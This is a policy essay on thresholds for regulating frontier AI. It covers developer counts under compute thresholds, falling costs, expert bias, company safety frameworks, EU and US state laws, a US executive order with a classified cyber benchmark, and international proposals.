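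The capability lines proposed so far can't trigger a safeguard by themselves, as critics say. But a commission can use them to decide which tests to develop, and experts have turned a general agreement into usable rules before. The NIH took 16 months to do so after the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, which would be slow for AI.

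## How many developers would be regulated, and where the experts work

The NIH could enforce its rules on recombinant DNA partly because few laboratories could do the work. Frontier AI looks similar for now, with about ten companies making the most capable models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. All except Amazon appear in Epoch AI's list of leading models up to May 2026. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it first among American open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

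The number depends on how far a company can fall behind and still count. In May, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159 on Epoch's index of capabilities, while those from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai scored between 150 and 152. For comparison, OpenAI gained eight points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A regulator could reasonably count four or five companies, or all ten. Either way, the group is about as small as the seven countries that began the nuclear suppliers' meetings in London. It is small mainly because frontier models are expensive to build, but the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

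### How many models a compute threshold would catch

California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to exceed that threshold, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would follow. Epoch estimated the compute of each year's largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of the run. It assumed that other models would fall below the largest one in roughly the same pattern they have since 2010. Its low and high scenarios assume different levels of spending and different numbers of models, both overall and close to the largest in compute.

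| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| New models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest one's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

These figures count models, and old models stay in the total, so the number of companies would grow more slowly. Thirty models might come from ten companies. But Epoch AI includes only publicly known models, and it counts a model and its retrained versions as one. The EU's lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP covers more models. Epoch has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that reach it, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

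Based on the last row of the table, a regulator could keep the group small by setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run and letting it rise as companies spend more. This would make sense if the danger came from an attacker's lead over defenders, which disappears when defenders have a similar model. It would make less sense for a model that can help someone build a virus, which stays just as dangerous after more advanced models are released.

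Any compute threshold also misses some capable models. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released six months later, with about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. The two models scored almost the same on Epoch's index (147 and 148), although xAI used about 86 times as much compute. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Moonshot used less than an eighth as much compute as xAI.

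### What a capability costs two years later

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did it for 0.04 cents. If development costs fell at the same rate and one company spent $100 million to develop a model with a dangerous capability, another could develop the same capability for about $7.7 million a year later, or about $592,000 after two years.

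Applying this trend to development is an assumption, because Roodman and Bye measured what customers pay to use a model, and some of the fall in price is unrelated to how hard the model is to build. A company can charge a premium for a new capability until its rivals catch up, which may be why prices fall 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other estimates also vary widely: *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving maths problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one test and 3.23-fold on another.

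| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.23-fold | $31 million | $9.6 million |
| 4.7-fold | $21 million | $4.5 million |
| 13-fold | $7.7 million | $592,000 |
| 24.5-fold | $4.1 million | $167,000 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the cost falls below $10 million within two years, an amount many companies and some universities could afford. Spending on salaries and failed experiments may fall more slowly than spending on computing, but latecomers can avoid many of the failures because others have already found out what works.

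A latecomer can also copy a stronger model by distillation, which means sending it many questions, recording the answers and training a cheaper model to give similar ones. The cheaper model gains much of the stronger model's ability without a large training run, so its training compute is a poor measure of what it can do. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American companies accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models, although prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models.

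Existing laws mostly do not cover small developers that distil models cheaply. New York's frontier AI law originally covered distilled models, but lawmakers removed that part in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. This threshold keeps the number of regulated developers small, but it exempts a start-up that distils a dangerous model for a few million dollars.

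### Limiting the first developer and limiting everyone else

Being the first developer to reach a new AI capability is getting more expensive. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. A rule for the first developer to reach a capability will therefore probably apply to only a handful of companies for years, while a rule for everyone who can reach it later has to cover a much larger and growing group.

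Open-weight models show how soon the second group appears. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Raschka found that it matched a score a proprietary model had first reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about four months in May 2026, up from three in October 2025. The lag for cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October 2026. According to Epoch AI, a model that runs on a consumer graphics card can match earlier frontier models within about a year.

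A safeguard that binds only the first developer therefore gives roughly two to seven months of protection before anyone can download a similar model. That may be long enough for software companies to fix the most serious flaws in their products, provided users install the fixes. In October, Epoch reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. A few months would help much less against a biological threat, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly.

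Limiting everyone else is harder than it was with recombinant DNA. That technique spread slowly at first, whereas a model's weights can spread as soon as they are published, and the developer can't recall them. An American law would also not cover many of those who publish weights. The researcher Nathan Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models*, given in October, includes a timeline of important open-weight releases, and every model on it from January to August 2026 came from a Chinese company. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members of the international network of government AI institutes, and China is not among them.

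The followers may depend on the leaders, though. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities that Chinese companies develop with their own chips, talent and data from those they derive from American work, for example by distillation or with smuggled chips. They argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese companies have much less computing power. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Chinese companies would probably need longer to reach a new capability alone than to match one an American company had already demonstrated. If so, limiting the leaders would delay the followers too, and a limit would gain more time than the measured lag suggests.

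### Where the experts work

The companies that a limit would bind also employ many of the people who could set it. California's law lets frontier developers design their own risk management because they "hold much of the relevant technical expertise", according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law. In Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers, industry's share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Universities rarely build frontier models. One exception is GLM-4.6, which Epoch's list of models credits to Tsinghua University and Z.ai.

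Governments have far fewer resources than the AI companies. In 2025, AISI had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a day. It offered most of its researchers between £65,000 and £145,000. The companies can pay much more, since Anthropic earns roughly $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. AISI has still recruited well. In its first year it hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI for senior posts, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government.

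Even with enough money, outside experts can't see everything a company knows about its models. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and it knows which experiments failed and which safeguards its own staff broke. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) points out that some risks now emerge while a model is still in development. An expert who sees only finished models will learn about those risks late.

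An expert body that excludes company staff therefore loses knowledge and makes worse estimates, but including them brings in the bias that counts against delegation in the simple model. The more closely company experts share their employers' interests, the worse this tradeoff becomes.

### Do company experts agree with their employers?

Some evidence suggests that money can compromise even outside experts. In 2024, OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a math test, under a contract that prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the time OpenAI announced a record score on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know OpenAI was involved. Nothing suggests the score was wrong, but outsiders had trusted the test partly because they thought it was independent.

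People also move between policy work and the companies. *Trust but Verify* names 18 writers and advisers. One writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports under the law. These moves show how few people have the relevant skills, and that a strict ban on industry ties would have to cover future jobs as well as present ones. They are not evidence that anyone changed the report to please a future employer.

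Many company staff also have a financial reason to stay loyal because they own shares. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, risked losing shares they had already earned.

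Others have dissented publicly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal. The 1,171 employees who signed a request for tools to pace AI development weren't all dissenting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal in September 2026, so at least some of his staff were agreeing with him.

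Employees' views vary, so it matters a lot which employees are chosen as members. Companies are unlikely to nominate their critics. A government can choose people who have shown that they will disagree with their employers, but it risks picking people who share its own views.

### How to get the knowledge without the bias

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel that advises regulators and can alert them to risks. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members for two years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* bars members from working for an AI provider during their term or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any interest that might compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

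These rules exclude current employees but not former ones. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, both worked at OpenAI before joining the panel, and Hilton signed the 2024 letter. This is a sensible compromise, but inside knowledge goes out of date quickly, and even a member who left a company on the day of appointment would have knowledge that was two years old by the end of the term. The ban also ends with the term, so a member can take a job at a company the next day. A waiting period would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would put off candidates who can earn far more in industry.

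At least four fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of the EU or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no more than three can come from any one of those countries. This helps the panel look legitimate across Europe, but the frontier developers are all American or Chinese, and the European Commission's list of members includes only two Americans and one Chinese national. Most members work in academia. Members are paid for leading or contributing to a task only if the AI Office requested the task, which suits people who already have a salary.

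The ozone treaty's technical panel, by contrast, includes company employees, and those whose employers sell substitutes have a reason to favour a stricter limit. AI developers mostly sell competing versions of the same product, so a strict limit on capabilities would hurt all of them. That gives them less reason to expose each other's excuses. They disagree more about open weights. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would hurt Moonshot, which publishes its best models, and help Anthropic, which doesn't. Employees of rival companies could usefully check each other on that question, at least.

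Secondments are a middle way, in which a company lends a researcher to the expert body for perhaps a year. The researcher's knowledge is up to date, but their career still depends on the company. The body can reduce the resulting bias by paying the salary itself, keeping the researcher away from their employer's models and not giving them a vote. But the researcher will still know what they learned about other companies when they return to their employer, so those companies may be reluctant to share secrets.

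Guaranteed access to models would give independent experts better information without adding people who have a stake in the answer. AISI lacks this guarantee because no law requires companies to let it test their models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI regained access after 17 days, more than a quarter of the 64 days that separated Kimi K3.1 Pro from the proprietary model it matched.

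Members of the EU panel can ask for company information if a third of the panel, or 20 members, support the request. The AI Office may refuse, for example because of trade secrets or doubts about data security. Three members can also request a public hearing, where company experts can give evidence but not vote. Hearings and guaranteed access to company information would together probably supply most of what a panel needs. They would be less likely to reveal what people know but don't write down, such as which of a company's safety tests its own researchers distrust. A few non-voting secondees could help with that.

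## The AI thresholds set so far and the governments behind them

Developers, legislatures and an intelligence agency have already set thresholds for frontier AI, without an expert commission and mostly without mature science. The table compares the main ones as they stood in December 2026.

| Threshold | Who set it | What it measures | Has it moved? | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
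| Company safety frameworks | Each developer | Dangerous capabilities, mostly by the company's own tests | Often | The company, and officials in states that hold companies to their frameworks |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute | No | European Commission |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | State legislatures | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute | No, though New York dropped other tests | State authorities |
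| Executive Order 14409 | US security agencies | Cyber capabilities, by a classified benchmark | Unknown outside government | Nobody, under the order itself |

### How developers revised their own limits

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to publish the levels at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risks below those levels. Most leading developers now have a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will add when a model has one. The company writes the thresholds, chooses most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed one. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, partly because none of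 the 16 employees it surveyed thought it could.

These thresholds have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against theft and biological misuse, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent that July, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But both companies have also loosened their frameworks as models came close to the thresholds.

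Anthropic made one such change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Its security standard for models above the threshold had required protection against theft of model weights by most employees, except those a foreign state had recruited. The revised standard also excluded other "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned this because the company had not disclosed how many employees had that access.

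OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, which would put them above its "high" threshold. In April it revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Critics replied that the least careful company could now lower the standard for everyone, which is the kind of pressure Anterola and colleagues describe.

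The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. It substituted regular public risk reports, a safety roadmap and a list of measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, said that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

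Revising a limit can be reasonable, and companies have sometimes added thresholds, as Google DeepMind did for harmful manipulation in September 2025. But ICRP's revision for radiation workers made its limit stricter, while each of these three changes gave the company that made it more freedom shortly before or after the company needed it. Kaplan's reason is the one that the theory of time inconsistency predicts. Keeping the promise to stop required little sacrifice in 2023, when no model was close to the threshold, and a great deal in 2026. An expert body might have made the same changes, but it would not have been relaxing a rule for itself.

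### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute rather than capabilities. Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, and the Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for the numbers they chose. President Biden's administration introduced the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in an executive order in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025, but states have since written the same threshold into law. Like the toxicologists' factor of 100, it seems to have spread largely because it already existed. California adopted it in SB 53 later in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 now use the same definition.

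The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a company whose model exceeds it may argue that the model is still less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and its amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. This is the strong form of delegation, except that the Commission holds the power instead of a body of experts. The threshold had not changed by August 2026.

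The experts on the EU's scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the stricter class. The Commission may then investigate, and it can put a model in that class even if the model's training compute was below the threshold. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but it puts a warning on record, and the Commission would have to justify ignoring it if something went wrong.

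Crossing any of these thresholds triggers duties for the developer but doesn't by itself stop a release. In the EU, the developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In California, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The legislature therefore decided which developers need capability thresholds, but each company sets its own. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is a little like the rule that the European Commission must explain departures from EFSA's advice, except that the company explains a departure from its own earlier position.

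California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, that pays for about 13 minutes of compute and infrastructure. Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

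Supporters see these laws mainly as a way to collect evidence. In their Carnegie report on SB 53, Ziosi and twelve co-authors describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench a bad policy and waiting may leave people unprotected. Published frameworks and incident reports should help later lawmakers choose better rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable case for a first law, but SB 53 has only a weak mechanism for updating it. A state department must reassess the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

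California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and New York's passed the first version of the RAISE Act in 2025. Both bills would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill and a year later signed the milder SB 53, which requires developers to disclose risks but doesn't ban the release of dangerous models. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's by removing the ban and keeping the disclosure requirement. The March 2026 amendments also removed a test that would have limited the law to models that cost more than $100 million in compute.

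President Trump opposes even these milder laws. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that seeks to discourage state AI laws and asks for federal legislation to override them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

### Executive Order 14409

The clearest case of a government delegating an AI threshold to specialists also began under Trump. In April 2026 Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials responsible for computer security. Trump declined to sign an early draft of an order on the subject because he considered it too restrictive. On 2 June he signed a similar order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A forum post, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, reports that the only major change from the leaked draft was to shorten the government's review period from 90 days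 to 30.

Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive US networks, works with the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, on a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold, and the NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which the government helps choose. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using the process to create a compulsory licence.

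The arrangement has some of the features that helped earlier limits succeed. The NSA has expertise because its staff find and exploit software flaws for a living. Cyber capabilities are also easier to test than biological ones, and only a few companies can build models that are likely to qualify. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), a response from staff at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the combination of a benchmark, a process for identifying dangerous models and closer work with industry.

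They also identified several gaps. The threshold doesn't cover biological weapons or AI that speeds up AI research. It may miss models that companies keep for internal use, which can be their most capable. The order gives outside evaluators no clear role. Thirty days may also be too short for a firm conclusion, since evaluators who work with the companies have already struggled with short deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order provides no new money and doesn't make clear who will have the resources to build the benchmark.

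The NSA's director also has little independence. The president can dismiss the director at any time, and Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh in April 2025 without giving a public reason. In Majone's terms, the director is an ordinary agent rather than a trustee, so the arrangement provides expertise but can't make a government's promise more believable. The arrangement is also easy to abolish because, unlike the fine-particle limit, it isn't based on an act of Congress. A new president could revoke the order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's.

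### What secrecy gains and what it costs

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the benchmark and thresholds are classified, and the White House has chosen not to publish the framework, which is unclassified and contains the rules for taking part.

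Classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect, as Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. It also keeps the test useful, because a developer that had the questions could train a model to pass, or to fail in order to avoid review. The NSA can also include unpatched flaws in real software, which would be unsafe in a public test. The export-control lists for nuclear and chemical equipment also drew on secret knowledge.

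But the supplier groups publish those lists. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that AI thresholds could work the same way. American export rules have long stated what encryption key length or chip performance triggers control, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A developer should likewise be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the model.

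The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because anyone can read the length of an encryption key in a product's documentation, whereas finding out what a model can do requires a test. If the test is secret, the public threshold has to be either a rough proxy, such as training compute, or a description in words, which would invite disputes like those that followed the bird flu papers. De Mooy accepts this and would use the public threshold only to decide which models to review. Reviewers could then use the classified benchmark for the harder task of determining how dangerous each one is.

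Secrecy about the framework is harder to defend. Publishing the length of a review, the grounds for extending it and the way to appeal would not reveal software flaws to attackers. De Mooy estimates that about 100 organisations have early access to restricted models, but the government has published no criteria for choosing them. Early access could give a bank several extra weeks to repair its systems, or a software company a head start over its competitors.

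The secrecy also favours companies that already take part. Suppose the threshold is a score between 0 and 100 that developers can approximate with their own tests. If the NSA designated a company's model that scored 60 but not its model that scored 40, the company knows that the threshold lies between those scores, while a company that has never submitted a model has no such information. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies outside the briefings might have to decide whether to join without having read the terms. Smaller developers have complained about this, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding who gets ahead.

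Classifying the benchmark also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Outsiders can calculate how uncertain AISI's published results for Mythos Preview are, but they can't do this for the classified benchmark, or notice if officials raise the threshold for a favoured company. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. The centres' staff already have security clearances, so this would catch some errors without revealing the test.

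The main civilian source of public evidence has weakened. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had been testing models and publishing some of the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in June officials told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

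Outsiders don't know some basic facts about the scheme. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework, but Semafor's sources said that these companies had not seen its details before a briefing on 4 August. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part. Allies are in the same position. Axios asked whether foreign governments could become trusted partners, but the EU declined to comment and Britain didn't reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

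### How voluntary is the scheme?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Fable 5, the publicly available model. Anthropic's frontier models were unavailable for 19 days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it released the model widely on 9 July, after the administration approved.

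Critics with different politics have concluded that the United States now licenses AI models. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", because each company has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, reached much the same conclusion in June. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects to a hidden evaluation whose reasoning the public will never see.

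Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have used this order to impose a licence, because the order relies on no existing statute that would allow one. The critics could still be right, because although the order has no penalties, the government has other powers, such as export controls, and a company can't easily separate a request under the order from the threat of those powers. But the evidence that OpenAI was pressured is indirect. The company said it had limited the release at the government's request and did not say what it expected to happen if it refused.

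The June restrictions also rested on officials' own view of the danger rather than on the threshold, which the agencies had until August to finish. The officials may have been right, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done the same. But the government was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to call the company a supply-chain risk, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the restrictions were a response to the model and how much to the dispute. If the threshold had been public, they could at least have compared the model with it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

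### Which governments accept costly limits

Governments have readily endorsed the idea of thresholds. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals for shared thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris summit produced no thresholds. Its declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

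The American government took a leading American company's best models off the market for almost three weeks, which shows that it will accept an economic cost. It has been much less willing to bind itself. A March 2026 White House policy document, quoted in ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026), advised that "Congress should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and favored existing regulators and industry-led standards instead. This position leaves room for an advisory committee, but it is hard to reconcile with an independent body whose limits take effect automatically.

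In September the White House again chose self-regulation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open.

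Because there are only six signatories, the companies could in principle watch each other as closely as the members of the Australia Group do, but a developer can't see what a rival found in its internal tests. The audits could fill this gap if the companies shared the results. At the announcement, the leaders described procedures for reviewing risks but named no capability that would oblige a company to stop, which is less than the companies had promised in Seoul two years earlier.

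On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee has asked for such a law. Waiting for other countries protects British companies from a rule that their competitors don't have to follow, but it means that Britain takes on no burden until the others do.

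LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that a few days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" on human-centred AI. The negotiations took only two months after King Charles III invited the participants to Scotland. The companies probably don't expect the principles to burden them much, since they agreed to them so quickly.

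The EU has gone furthest in accepting binding rules, with a legal threshold, an enforcer and large fines. But most of the companies that must obey are American or Chinese, so the EU is giving up less than it appears to. Foreign farmers likewise bore much of the cost of its ban on hormone-treated beef, which has lasted for decades. A better test of the EU's resolve would be a fine that led an American developer to withdraw its models from European businesses, or one against Mistral, the leading French developer. The Commission has already yielded to complaints about another part of the AI Act. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months.

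China has had binding rules for chatbots since August 2023. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public must pass a security assessment and register the service if it could influence public opinion. The accompanying technical standard sets pass marks for a model's answers, which the Western laws lack. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5% on a list of harmless questions. Acceptable answers have to respect "core socialist values", among other things, so the standard mostly measures political and social content.

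This shows that a government can impose a numerical pass mark on AI companies when it cares enough about the result, but not that China would accept a limit on dangerous capabilities, which would slow its companies in a race with American ones. China's official statements are sympathetic. In September 2025 Chinese authorities published a governance framework that warns of AI-assisted weapons and loss of human control, and China has proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But the framework isn't binding, and Chinese companies continue to publish the weights of their best models. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this required little of either country because neither had plans to hand that decision to a machine.

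In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts, who would summarise the evidence on AI every year without recommending policies. In February 2026 it held a rare recorded vote on expert advice about AI, in which 117 countries, including China, supported the panel's proposed members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although the panel cannot set or even propose a threshold.

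## Proposals for an expert commission on AI thresholds, tested against the conditions

No government has an expert commission that sets thresholds for frontier AI. California came closest with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models, according to the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The board's nine members would have included specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, and officials would have needed its approval for yearly updates to the bill's compute threshold.

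Current proposals range from a treaty body that could stop a training run to a United Nations panel that would only write reports. They also differ in who the experts would be, what would lead them to revise a threshold, and which politicians could overrule them.

### A treaty body that could stop a training run

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every mental task. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit superintelligence until someone can build it safely.

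The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Training DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can already download, took about four times the treaty's limit. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. For any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, because such research lets developers do more with the same compute.

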